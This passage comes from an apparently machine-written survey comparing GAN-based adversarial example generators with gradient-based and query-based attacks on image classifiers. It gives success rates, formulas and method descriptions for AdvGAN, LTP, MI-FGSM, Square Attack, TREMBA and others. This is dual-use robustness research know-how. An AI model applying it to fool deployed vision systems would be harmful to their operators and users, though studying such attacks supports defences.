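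This result is still useful for the full-access comparison because it is the only AdvGAN figure for the once-secret network. AdvGAN had a success rate of 6.1% without access to the weights, while a single 100-step PGD run with full access had 6.4%. Full access should be a large advantage, so the near tie suggests that one PGD run was a weak search on this network. Square Attack also beat PGD with 50 restarts, which suggests that the network's gradients were somewhat misleading. So a generator can beat a modest PGD baseline here without being an especially strong attack.

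### Both attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks

Wang and Yu's experiment avoids the problem of two different networks. Besides the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, they attacked one trained on pictures generated by PGD and one trained to resist a generator that was itself being trained to fool it. For each classifier, they trained four new generators. Two received the picture and differed in size, one received only random numbers, and one received only the correct label. The table shows accuracy under attack and the gap in success rates calculated from those accuracies.

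| Classifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | Best generator | Generator's shortfall against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.59% | 57.31% | 1.32% | 6.08% | 5.2 points |
| Trained with a generator | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% | 53.68% | 10.3 points |
| Trained on PGD's pictures | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% | 70.15% | 38.5 points |

On the PGD-trained classifier, PGD succeeded on 45.3% of the pictures that the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack, and the best generator succeeded on 6.8%. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, succeeded on 36.7%. The PGD baseline used only ten steps, so the gap between the generator and the best possible attack is probably even wider.

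These figures also show that an attack's success rate on an undefended network can say little about its success rate on a defended one. The larger of the two generators that took the image as input had a success rate of 93.4% on the undefended classifier. When the same design was trained from scratch against the PGD-trained classifier, its success rate was 5.4%.

Wang and Yu conclude that the robust classifier gave the generators little to learn from. The results suggest that inadequate training, as well as any lack of capacity, limited the generators. The most successful generator against the PGD-trained classifier received only the label, so it could produce just ten changes, one for each class. A generator that receives the image can usually infer its class, so it could have produced much the same ten changes. Its lower success rate means that training did not find even this simple solution.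 A better loss function or longer training might therefore have narrowed the gap, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Giving the generator the target's gradients

The result was very different in Dong and colleagues' 2020 experiment, where the generator came within half a point of 20-step PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. This may be because it received the classifier's gradients for each picture it attacked, while Wang and Yu's generators received only a picture, a label or random numbers.

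Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, set out this choice in three designs. Their "naive attacker" is a network that receives only the picture x. The "gradient attacker" receives the picture and the gradient of the classifier's loss:

$$\delta = g\left(x,\ \nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

where g is the attack network and δ the change it produces. A third design applies the same network twice and computes a new gradient in between, much like two steps of PGD with a learned update rule. Jiang and colleagues expected the added gradient to make the attack stronger.

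There is good reason to expect this on a robust classifier in particular. An attack network without the gradient has to learn how the classifier will respond to every possible picture, whereas one given the gradient starts from the direction that FGSM would follow. FGSM alone had a success rate of 36.7% on Wang and Yu's PGD-trained classifier. To supply the gradient, the attacker needs the target's weights for every attack and has to compute at least one gradient per picture.

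"Full access" therefore covers two comparisons. Wang and Yu found a gap of 38.5 points for a generator that works alone after training, which is the best direct evidence on an adversarially trained photograph classifier. Dong and colleagues' result suggests a gap of about half a point when the generator receives fresh gradients. The two studies used different classifiers, generators and training methods, so the gradients may not account for all of the difference between the two gaps.

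AdvGAN did well on MNIST even though it received no gradients after training. The data may be part of the reason. Haldar and Song show that their theory covers AdvGAN's loss as a special case if the penalty on large changes is heavy enough. Their bound on the generator size needed is much lower for handwritten digits, which vary in far fewer ways than photographs. But AdvGAN also had a Carlini-Wagner loss and a discriminator, which Wang and Yu's generators lacked, and nobody has separated these effects.

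### AdvGAN's results on "defended" models

The AdvGAN paper contains another table that readers could mistake for a full-access test of adversarial training. It lists fifteen defended networks, and AdvGAN has the highest success rate on fourteen of them, with rates from 5.6 to 29.5%. These are the figures for the five networks trained on PGD's pictures:

| Network | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | AdvGAN |
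|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

The attacks had full access only to the undefended versions of these networks. Xiao and colleagues assume a "weaker threat model", in which the attacker does not know about the defence. They made the adversarial images using the original network, then tested them on a network of the same design that had gone through adversarial training. This is a transfer attack with the undefended network as the substitute. *AdvGAN++* (2019), which tests a variant of AdvGAN, uses the same procedure.

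Wang and Yu's figures show how much this procedure can understate an attack. Pictures that PGD made using an ordinary network reduced the accuracy of their PGD-trained classifier from 75.30% to 74.23%, a success rate of 1.4%. PGD had a success rate of 45.3% when run directly on that classifier. The best generator trained on an ordinary network was similarly ineffective, reducing the accuracy of a second PGD-trained classifier from 75.71% to 74.56%.

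Mistakes the networks make without an attack may also account for much of the success on CIFAR-10. The AdvGAN paper doesn't report the defended networks' clean accuracy, but Mądry and colleagues do for two CIFAR-10 networks trained on pictures altered by PGD. The smaller network misclassified 20.6% of unaltered pictures, and the wider one 12.7%. If AdvGAN's two CIFAR-10 targets had similar error rates without an attack and the table counts every wrong answer, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner added almost no errors, and AdvGAN added only eight or nine percentage points. With full access, PGD reduced the wider network's accuracy to 45.8%, an error rate of 54.2%.

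The choice of baseline attacks also favoured AdvGAN. Xiao and colleagues set the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence margin to zero, so its loss did not reward pushing an image further once the original network misclassified it. An image that only just crosses that network's decision boundary is likely to fail on any network whose boundary lies in a slightly different place. AdvGAN's loss had the same zero margin, but its other terms do not stop the generator from changing the image more than necessary.

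The table doesn't include PGD, but Bai and colleagues added it when they repeated the test for AI-GAN. Of their twelve defended networks, PGD had a higher success rate than AdvGAN on seven, and AI-GAN had a higher rate than PGD on ten. Most of the margins are small, and all the CIFAR-10 rates for the three attacks lie between 8 and 13%. AdvGAN's rate on the PGD-trained ResNet-32 is 9.3%, compared with 29.5% in the original AdvGAN paper.

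A different way of counting could explain both facts. During training, Bai and colleagues draw target labels at random from all the classes. If they did the same in the test, about one CIFAR-10 picture in ten already belonged to its target class, and an attack with no effect would score about 10% on an accurate classifier. They don't say whether they excluded such pictures from the test, so small differences around 10% are weak evidence that any of these attacks worked.

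### No test against AutoAttack on current defences

A generator that matched PGD on a robust classifier could still have a much lower success rate than the best search. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast form of adversarial training. The network's clean accuracy was 79.81%. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 51.31% under 50-step PGD and to 42.43% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore succeeded on 35.7% of the images the network had classified correctly and AutoAttack on 46.8%, a gap of 11 points.

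The difference is smaller on some other defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes results for a CIFAR-10 network with a 2025 defence called EMFF:

| Attack on the EMFF network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.10% |
| FGSM | 62.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.92% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.75% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 30 steps | 51.78% |
| Worst result for each picture from all the rows above | 50.38% |
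| AutoAttack | 49.10% |

PGD and Carlini-Wagner had almost equal success rates but fooled the network on some different pictures, so combining the attacks lowered its accuracy further. Like most work on defences, the 2026 paper did not test a generator.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a trained generator with AutoAttack on the networks in RobustBench. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared PAR-AdvGAN with attacks designed for transfer. They used ordinary ImageNet networks and three trained on adversarial pictures from other networks, which is an older and weaker defence. *AT-GAN* (2019) reports the highest average success rate against adversarially trained models when the attacker has full access, but its pictures do not have to stay within a small perturbation budget.

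Current defences would suit such a test well, because attack success rates against them are far below 100%. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports AutoAttack success rates of 26 to 28% on four leading ImageNet defences, so a weaker attack could score clearly lower.

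## Comparing them when only a substitute model is available

In a transfer attack, near-perfect success on the substitute is a poor guide to success on the target. In a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, a basic iterative gradient search fooled its substitute, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the pictures but fooled the target, Inception-v3, on only 17.7%. The LTP generator scored 99.6% on ResNet-50 and 98.8% on Inception-v3. The best recent gradient methods have since caught up on convolutional networks like these, and they are well ahead on ViT, a standard vision transformer (a network that splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another).

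### Why a stronger search can transfer worse

The basic search in the benchmark, I-FGSM, is ten-step PGD without a random start. It raised the success rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6%, from 49.2% with single-step FGSM. But on networks the search had no access to, the extra steps lowered the success rate, from 54.6% to 36.5% on VGG-16 and from 11.9% to 7.5% on ViT. According to *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Kurakin and colleagues had already found on ImageNet that multi-step FGSM was stronger than the one-step version with full access but transferred less well.

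Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, compare this to overfitting in ordinary training. The substitute corresponds to the training data, the target to the test data, and the pixel values to the weights that training adjusts. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, and the search fits all of them to one network's response to one picture. A longer search exploits more of the features of that response that many networks share, but also more of those specific to ResNet-50.

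Targeted attacks overfit the substitute model most severely. In Niu and colleagues' tests, a ten-step search with momentum made ResNet-50 return the chosen label on 98.1% of the pictures. DenseNet-121 returned that label on 0.2% of the same pictures, and four other ordinary networks never did.

### What training on many pictures adds

A generator trained on a substitute f_s has to find one set of weights w that works across n training pictures:

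$$\max_w \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\big(f_s(x_k+G_w(x_k)),\ y_k\big)$$

Sharing weights across pictures causes the amortisation gap, which handicaps a generator when the attacker has full access, but sharing can help in a transfer attack. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is the sum of a part that most networks share and a part peculiar to the substitute. On the first picture these are +2 and −3, so a gradient search lowers the pixel, although raising it would do more damage on other networks. On two more pictures the shared part is still +2, while the peculiar part is +2 on one and +1 on the other. The peculiar parts average zero over the three pictures, so the average gradient is +2. Training updates a generator's weights using this kind of average, which pushes the generator towards raising the pixel.

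The generator usually trains on many pictures but against only one network, so the averaging removes only the quirks that vary from picture to picture. If ResNet-50 has a weakness that affects every picture but that other networks lack, the generator will learn to exploit it.

The pattern that survives training can also be very narrow. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined an LTP generator trained on VGG-16 and found nearly the same circular texture on every image it altered. LTP's loss targets a layer with 512 channels, each responding to its own kind of visual feature. The attack left 424 of them largely unaffected, and the eight it disrupted most all respond to similar circular patterns. Transfer therefore depends on how strongly the target model reacts to that texture.

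With a budget of 10/255, this generator's fooling rate averaged 71.5% on 16 convolutional networks but 15.5% on seven transformers. In the earlier CDA experiments, random noise at the same budget had a fooling rate of 17 to 24% on three other ImageNet classifiers, so the generator may have done no better than noise on the transformers.

### Momentum, transformed inputs and flat maxima

Gradient methods responded by averaging in other ways. MI-FGSM averages over the steps of the search. It keeps a running total of past gradients and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total:

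$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}$$

The constant μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and the division stops a single large gradient from dominating. If μ is 1 and the scaled gradients at a pixel are 3, −1 and −1, I-FGSM raises the pixel once and lowers it twice. MI-FGSM's running totals are 3, 2 and 1, so it raises the pixel three times. In the benchmark, momentum increased the success rate on Inception-v3 from 17.7% to 37.4%.

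A second group of attacks averages over altered copies of the picture. Before computing each gradient, the attack applies random transformations T₁ to T_N, such as resizing, rotation or shuffling blocks of the picture:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\big(f(T_i(x_t)),\ y\big)$$

A change that works only at one exact position or scale contributes little to this average. DIM, an early attack of this kind, randomly resizes the picture and pads it back to a fixed size. It reached 57.1% on Inception-v3. L2T, which learns at every step which combination of transformations to apply, reached 90.7%. OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations of the adversarial picture, reached 98.7%.

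The third approach looks for a flat maximum, a region where the loss stays high if the picture changes slightly. RAP, an attack from 2022, writes this as a search within a search:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \ \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} L\big(f(x'+n),\ y\big)$$

Here B_ε(x) is the ball of allowed images, and n is the extra change, of size at most ε_n, that weakens the attack most. Suppose one candidate has a loss of 6 that drops to 1 nearby, while another has a loss of 5 that never drops below 4 nearby. The first scores higher under PGD's objective and the second under RAP's. The target's loss surface resembles the substitute's, but its peaks are in slightly different places, so the second candidate's loss is more likely to stay high on the target.

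RAP reached 63.0% on Inception-v3. MEF, which estimates the worst nearby point by sampling and reuses gradients it has already computed, reached 91.4%.

Seeking a flat region of the loss can weaken an attack if the loss there is low. Niu and colleagues attribute this problem to the usual sampling method, which averages gradients from random points around the current picture. Their attack, GGS, also picks random distances but places each new point in the direction of the previous point's gradient. On eight networks other than the substitute, three of them trained on adversarial pictures, this raised the mean success rate from 63.7% to 79.9%. Guiding the sampling with the accumulated gradient, as used in momentum, gave only 58.8%, though it slightly improved the attack on the substitute.

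An attacker with several substitutes can also average over them, which none of these methods does. In the benchmark, attacking four convolutional networks at once raised the success rate on ViT to 32.2%, from 14.5% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone.

### The benchmark on undefended networks

Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with a budget of 16/255. Untargeted searches took ten steps of 1.6/255, and the substitute was ResNet-50 unless the paper specifies another. The other undefended networks were three convolutional ones (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The last column is the mean over these seven, calculated from the published figures. The benchmark lists CDA as CDTP.

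| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mean of seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient searches** | | | | | |
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| L2T | 99.5% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 85.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
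| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| **Generators** | | | | | |
| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1% | 90.1% | 79.8% | 18.1% | 50.7% |
| DSVA | 68.0% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 56.3% | 68.9% |
| CDA | 97.1% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 38.3% | 76.7% |
| LTP | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 53.5% | 87.5% |

Every generator in the table has a higher average success rate than I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, with LTP ahead by more than 50 points, but all of them do worse than OPS. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark had ranked generators first, but it compared them with older gradient methods.

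LTP and OPS are effectively tied on all three convolutional targets. On Inception-v3, for example, LTP leads by one image out of 1,000. Nearly all of OPS's overall lead comes from ViT and PiT. LTP and MEF have almost the same mean, but which one is ahead depends on the target. LTP leads on all three convolutional networks and two of the four transformers, but trails by 15 points on ViT and 11 on PiT.

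DSVA addresses this weakness on transformers. Its loss uses features from vision models trained with DINO and MAE, two methods that don't need labels. It has the highest success rate of any generator on ViT, but it beats LTP there by less than three points and does much worse on the other three transformers.

LTP's loss on middle-layer features can't be the whole reason for its success, because a gradient search can use such features too. BFA, the best search of this kind in the benchmark, suppresses features specific to the substitute and strengthens ones that are likely to transfer. It reached 84.8% on Inception-v3 and 52.7% on ViT, which nearly matches LTP on ViT but is 14 points lower on Inception-v3. The two losses differ in detail, so this comparison is only a rough test of what training on many pictures contributes.

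At a budget of 16/255, the success rates of LTP and OPS on the convolutional targets are both too close to 100% to rank the two attacks. Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest that a budget of 8/255 would separate LTP from MEF and OPS much better, since LTP fooled Inception-v3 only half as often at 8/255 as at 16/255.

### Which network trained each generator

For the gradient searches, the ResNet-50 column gives results with full access to the target model. Reading the generators' figures the same way is risky because the benchmark's table of generators does not name the networks used to train them, although the benchmark generally uses ResNet-50 as the substitute unless stated otherwise. DSVA was trained with DINO and MAE features, so its 68.0% on ResNet-50 is a transfer result.

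The results for GE-AdvGAN, a descendant of AdvGAN that edits the gradients used to update the generator, suggest the same. Its success rate was 68.1% on ResNet-50 but about 90% on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2. An attack normally works best on the network it was built to fool, so this generator was probably trained against a network other than ResNet-50. The table therefore doesn't show that GE-AdvGAN trails I-FGSM by 31 points with full access.

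The uncertainty affects the other columns as well. If one of the generators had been trained against Inception-v3, its score in that column would not measure transfer. Zhao and colleagues trained their own versions of CDA and LTP against ResNet-50, and the success rates on Inception-v3 were within two points of the benchmark's at the same budget. The two generators' high scores in that column therefore do not depend on training against Inception-v3. There is no similar check for ViT.

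The gradient results are also fairly consistent between studies. Using ResNet-50 and the same budget, Niu and colleagues measured 85.0% on Inception-v3 and 49.7% on ViT for PGN, a flat-maximum attack, compared with 85.5% and 50.1% in the benchmark. The MI-FGSM results on Inception-v3 differed more, at 44.2% against 37.4%. One possible reason is that the studies used different ResNet-50 weights, since newer versions have had training that makes them harder to fool. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence about the attacks.

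### Targeted attacks

Wang and colleagues gave the gradient searches 300 steps for targeted attacks. The paper's averages cover all 13 networks, including ResNet-50 and five defended models on which most targeted attacks fail. The table also gives the mean over the seven undefended targets, calculated from the individual results.

| Attack | Type | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Mean of seven targets | Mean of all 13 |
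|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Search | 100.0% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| M3D | Generator | 88.5% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 61.9% | 46.8% |
| Everywhere | Search | 99.8% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| TTP | Generator | 71.1% | 32.8% | 8.0% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| OPS | Search | 84.4% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 23.7% | 37.7% |
| Logit attack | Search | 57.2% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 14.8% |

TTP is the generator from *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, which matches the features of pictures from the target class. M3D is based on the theory that success on an unseen network depends on how well the attack works on the substitutes and how much the substitutes can disagree. It therefore trains the generator against two classifiers and penalises disagreement between them. This may explain its 25-point lead over TTP on the seven targets, but it also means M3D learned from two networks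 while L2T used one.

A gradient method's rank in targeted attacks doesn't guarantee its rank in untargeted ones, or vice versa. The Everywhere attack divides the picture into small regions and attacks all of them, so that a network predicts the target class whichever region it relies on. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, beat it by 24 points. OPS, the strongest untargeted search, fell behind both generators on undefended networks.

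Whether GAN-based attacks or gradient search appears to win depends on the baseline. On the seven targets, M3D beats the logit attack by 47 points but loses to L2T by 16.

The logit attack's low score is surprising because Zhao, Liu and Larson used this attack in 2021 to argue that researchers had underestimated simple gradient attacks. It directly raises the target label's logit. Earlier tests had stopped after a few steps, before targeted transfer had levelled off. They found that a simple search could transfer well with enough iterations, without a network trained for each target class. More steps can help a targeted attack even though they weaken untargeted I-FGSM.

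In the benchmark, the logit attack ran for 300 steps but succeeded on only 57.2% of the pictures against ResNet-50, the substitute model it had full access to. In Niu and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM reached 98.1% on ResNet-50 in ten steps. A 300-step search with full access should do at least as well, so a software fault or mismatched network weights may have lowered the logit attack's success rate. The average of 14.8% is therefore too doubtful to count as evidence against the 2021 finding.

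Like AdvGAN, TTP needs a separate generator for each target label, whereas a gradient search needs no preparation for a new label. The TTP code that Naseer, Khan and colleagues released covers only ten of ImageNet's thousand labels. *CLIP-Guided Networks for Transferable Targeted Attacks* calls the need for separate generators a heavy computational burden when there are many labels, and describes attacks that, like AI-GAN, use a single generator for all labels.

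### Comparing across categories

Wang and colleagues warn against using their tables to compare different categories of attack, such as generators and input transformations, because the categories are not mutually exclusive. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and testing how well attacks from different categories combine, though their benchmark does not test such combinations.

This omission probably puts gradient attacks at a disadvantage. Niu and colleagues combined GGS with DIM and measured the mean success rate on nine networks, including the substitute and three networks trained on adversarial images. DIM alone scored 51.3%, GGS alone 82.1% and the combination 90.1%. Adding L2T's transformations might likewise improve MEF.

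Generator training could also use techniques from the gradient methods. GE-AdvGAN already uses copies of the picture with altered frequencies during training. DRA fine-tunes the substitute before attacking it, and reached a 75.3% success rate on ViT with ResNet-50 as the substitute. An LTP generator trained on that fine-tuned network might transfer better to transformers, but the benchmark includes no such test.

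The tables still show how particular published attacks compare when run as designed, because every attack had the same pictures, budget and targets. They can't establish that one family is inherently stronger, since the attacks differ in their losses, their substitutes and the computation they use.

The attacks differ greatly in how much computation they use. I-FGSM computes ten gradients per picture, while GGS computes 200, because it samples 20 points at each of its ten steps. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but allows many gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks are strong because of the extra gradients. Giving I-FGSM 200 steps would be a poor way to make the comparison fair, because its problem is overfitting to the substitute model.

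Because GGS needs so many gradient computations per picture, a generator makes up for its training after fewer attacks than it would against ten-step PGD. CDA's training on paintings would involve about ten passes through 80,000 pictures, which take at least 800,000 gradient computations through the substitute, enough for GGS to attack 4,000 pictures. The generator also needs a collection of training pictures, which a search does not.

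### Newer generators and their baselines

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PAR-AdvGAN, their 2025 generator that makes repeated passes, transfers better than gradient-based attacks. They compared it with FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM, TI-FGSM and SINI-FGSM, the newest of which dates from 2020. In the 2026 benchmark, L2T's mean on the seven undefended targets is 35 points above DIM's, so a generator could beat all of PAR-AdvGAN's baselines and still be far behind current gradient searches.

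PAR-AdvGAN's best mean success rate was 72.8% with Inception-v3 as the substitute, while LTP's in the benchmark was 87.5%. We can't rank the two generators from these figures because the substitutes differed, and the choice of substitute makes a large difference. When Niu and colleagues switched the substitute from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, GGS's success rate fell from 60.2% to 27.9% on ViT and from 81.0% to 39.7% on PiT.

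*Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+* (2024) reports that its best version ran at 2,218 pictures per second and had a mean success rate 47.8 points above AdvGAN's and 5.9 points above GE-AdvGAN's. The gain over AdvGAN is large, but AdvGAN was not designed for transfer. Adding 5.9 points to GE-AdvGAN's benchmark mean would give about 57%, well below the means for LTP, MEF and L2T.

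NAT, the 2025 attack by Nakka and Alahi, is designed to avoid LTP's dependence on a single texture. It trains a separate generator for each channel of a VGG-16 layer so that each learns a different pattern. All 512 generators first train briefly on about 3% of ImageNet's training pictures. The 40 that transfer best to another network, DenseNet-121, then train on the full set. The table shows average fooling rates on 5,000 pictures at 10/255, with one attempt per picture.

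| Targets | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| 7 transformers | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% |

NAT's gains extend to all three groups, which supports the idea that a single recurring pattern limited the earlier generators. But NAT also used DenseNet-121, one of the 16 convolutional targets, to choose its generators. Choosing them with VGG-16 alone changed the results by less than two points in each group when the attacker could try all 40 on every picture. Nakka and Alahi do not report the same check for a single attempt, where choosing the right generator matters more.

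The preparation is also slow, since the 512 short training runs, at 15 minutes each, take 128 hours before any of the full ones begin. On transformers, even NAT's 25.0% is only just above the range that random noise reached on other classifiers at this budget. These tests compared NAT only with other generators, so we can't tell from its 12.5-point lead over LTP on convolutional networks how it would compare with MEF or OPS.

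## Comparing them when the target can only be queried or has no gradients

An attacker who can query the target can use its outputs to adjust the picture or retrain the substitute. On undefended ImageNet classifiers, a good search using only these outputs succeeds on more than 99% of pictures. Generators have worked better when used to help such a search than when used in place of it. AdvGAN, with an unreported number of queries, had success rates of 90 to 94% on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10.

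### Searching with the target's answers

The closest substitute for gradient search is to estimate the gradient from queries. Changing one pixel value at a time would take at least 150,528 queries for a single gradient on a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A cheaper method, known as NES (natural evolution strategy), changes all the values at once in b random directions u₁ to u_b:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{b\,\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{b} L\big(f(x'+\sigma u_k),\ y\big)\,u_k$$

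Here σ is the size of the trial change, and testing each direction takes one query. For a single pixel with σ = 0.01, suppose the loss is 1.05 after raising the pixel and 0.95 after lowering it. The estimate is (1.05 − 0.95)/(2 × 0.01), or 5, so the attack raises the pixel. With thousands of pixels the estimate is noisy, but the attack can follow it as PGD follows the true gradient.

Square Attack, one of the four parts of AutoAttack, doesn't estimate a gradient. As described in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), it starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by the full budget ε. It then picks a random square, moves all its values to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and queries the target. It keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label shrinks. On a 224 by 224 picture,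 the squares start about 50 pixels wide and end about 3 pixels wide.

The table compares Square Attack with Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients. Each could make up to 10,000 queries per picture at ε = 0.05. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| ImageNet classifier | Bandits: failures | Bandits: average queries | Square Attack: failures | Square Attack: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
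| Inception-v3 | 3.4% | 957 | 0.3% | 197 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 727 | 0.0% | 73 |
| VGG-16 | 2.0% | 394 | 0.0% | 31 |

On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half the pictures. Targeted attacks need many more queries. Square Attack still succeeded on every picture against Inception-v3 within a limit of 100,000 queries, but it needed 4,584 on average.

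These attacks need the target's score for every label. Their success falls sharply when a service returns only the top few scores or just the top label, as many do. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report in *SoK*, a survey of pitfalls in evaluating such attacks, that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time after 10,000 queries. Attacks that saw every score succeeded almost every time with the same number of queries.

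### AdvGAN's fixed and retrained substitutes

AdvGAN uses the answers to train a substitute, then trains its generator against the substitute with the same loss as in the full-access attack. Training one network to copy another's outputs is called distillation. In the simpler version, static distillation, the attacker queries the target f on ordinary pictures and trains the substitute f_s once to give matching answers. In dynamic distillation, the attacker alternates between updating the generator G and updating the substitute. Each update of the substitute also uses the target's answers to the generator's latest pictures:

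$$\min_{f_s}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f_s(x),\, f(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f_s(x+G(x)),\, f(x+G(x))\big)$$

where H is the cross-entropy between the two networks' outputs. Static distillation uses only the first term. Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on the five networks from their full-access experiments.

| Target | Fixed substitute | Retrained substitute | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
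| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% | 99.3% |

The fixed substitute worked best on model C, probably because it had the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, it may have done no better than an attack with no effect, which would score about 10% if the test includes pictures from the target class.

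Retraining helps because it corrects the substitute on the altered pictures the generator produces, while a fixed substitute was trained to match the target only on ordinary pictures. Suppose the generator finds a change that makes the substitute classify a 1 as a 7 with 90% confidence, while the target still gives "1" a probability of 95%. Training against a fixed substitute keeps reinforcing that change. If the attacker queries the target with the altered picture and trains the substitute on the answer, the substitute learns to classify it as a 1, and the generator has to find a different change.

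The generator gets all its gradients from the substitute, so its pictures must still transfer to the target, although Xiao and colleagues say the attack doesn't depend on transferability. Retraining makes transfer more likely, but success rates were still 4 to 7 percentage points lower than with full access on MNIST and 16 to 18 points lower on CIFAR-10.

The paper doesn't report how many queries either version used, but the retrained substitute received more answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from querying better pictures and how much from querying more of them. A control experiment could separate the two by using the same number of extra queries on ordinary pictures.

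Without a count of AdvGAN's training queries, we also can't tell how many pictures it must attack before it uses fewer queries than a search. AdvGAN needs queries only for training. If training took a million queries, an assumed figure, Square Attack would use as many after about 14,000 pictures, given its average on ResNet-50. With the average for targeted attacks on Inception-v3, the totals would be equal after about 220 pictures per target label. Both estimates assume equal success rates, which AdvGAN did not reach in its own tests. For scale, Suya and colleagues cite a method for copying CIFAR-10 classifiers without any real pictures that takes at least 4 million queries.

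In the published comparison, AdvGAN could query the target network, while the gradient attacks could only transfer images made on a different network. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial images made with PGD, AdvGAN succeeded 12.2% of the time, against 2.4% for FGSM and 2.5% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The result shows the value of query access, but not whether using a generator helps.

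### Retraining a substitute for a gradient search

A gradient search can also use a retrained substitute. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train a small network on the target's answers to 300 pictures, including the one under attack, and run three steps of MI-FGSM on that network. If the resulting picture doesn't fool the target, they add the target's answer to it to the training data, retrain the substitute and search a smaller region. This is close to dynamic distillation without the generator.

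With about 490 queries per picture, the retraining attack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet pictures for both ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B. Square Attack, with 500 queries, succeeded on 98% for ResNet-50 and 26% for ViT-B. The retraining attack's largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.122 on ResNet-50 and 0.144 on ViT-B, about twice the generous budget of 16/255. Square Attack had a limit of 0.25, and its ResNet-50 result looks weak compared with the original paper, where it fooled every picture with a limit of 0.05 and an average of 73 queries. The two papers may have used different ResNet-50 weights, but the Square Attack baseline needs checking before anyone relies on the comparison.

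The experiment does show that retraining on a few hundred answers can be enough when the substitute only has to copy the target around one picture, but each new picture requires another round of queries and training. AdvGAN's substitute has to be accurate around every picture the generator might receive.

### Searching inside a generator

TREMBA combines a generator with a query search. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, train an encoder that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder D that turns z into a change:

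$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(D(z))$$

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the change can't exceed ε. The encoder and decoder learn to fool a set of substitute models, with a Carlini-Wagner loss and no discriminator, so TREMBA is not strictly a GAN. To attack a new target, TREMBA starts from the encoder's z and uses NES to improve z instead of the pixels. Every trial is then a pattern the decoder learned from fooling the substitutes, so TREMBA tests far fewer useless directions.

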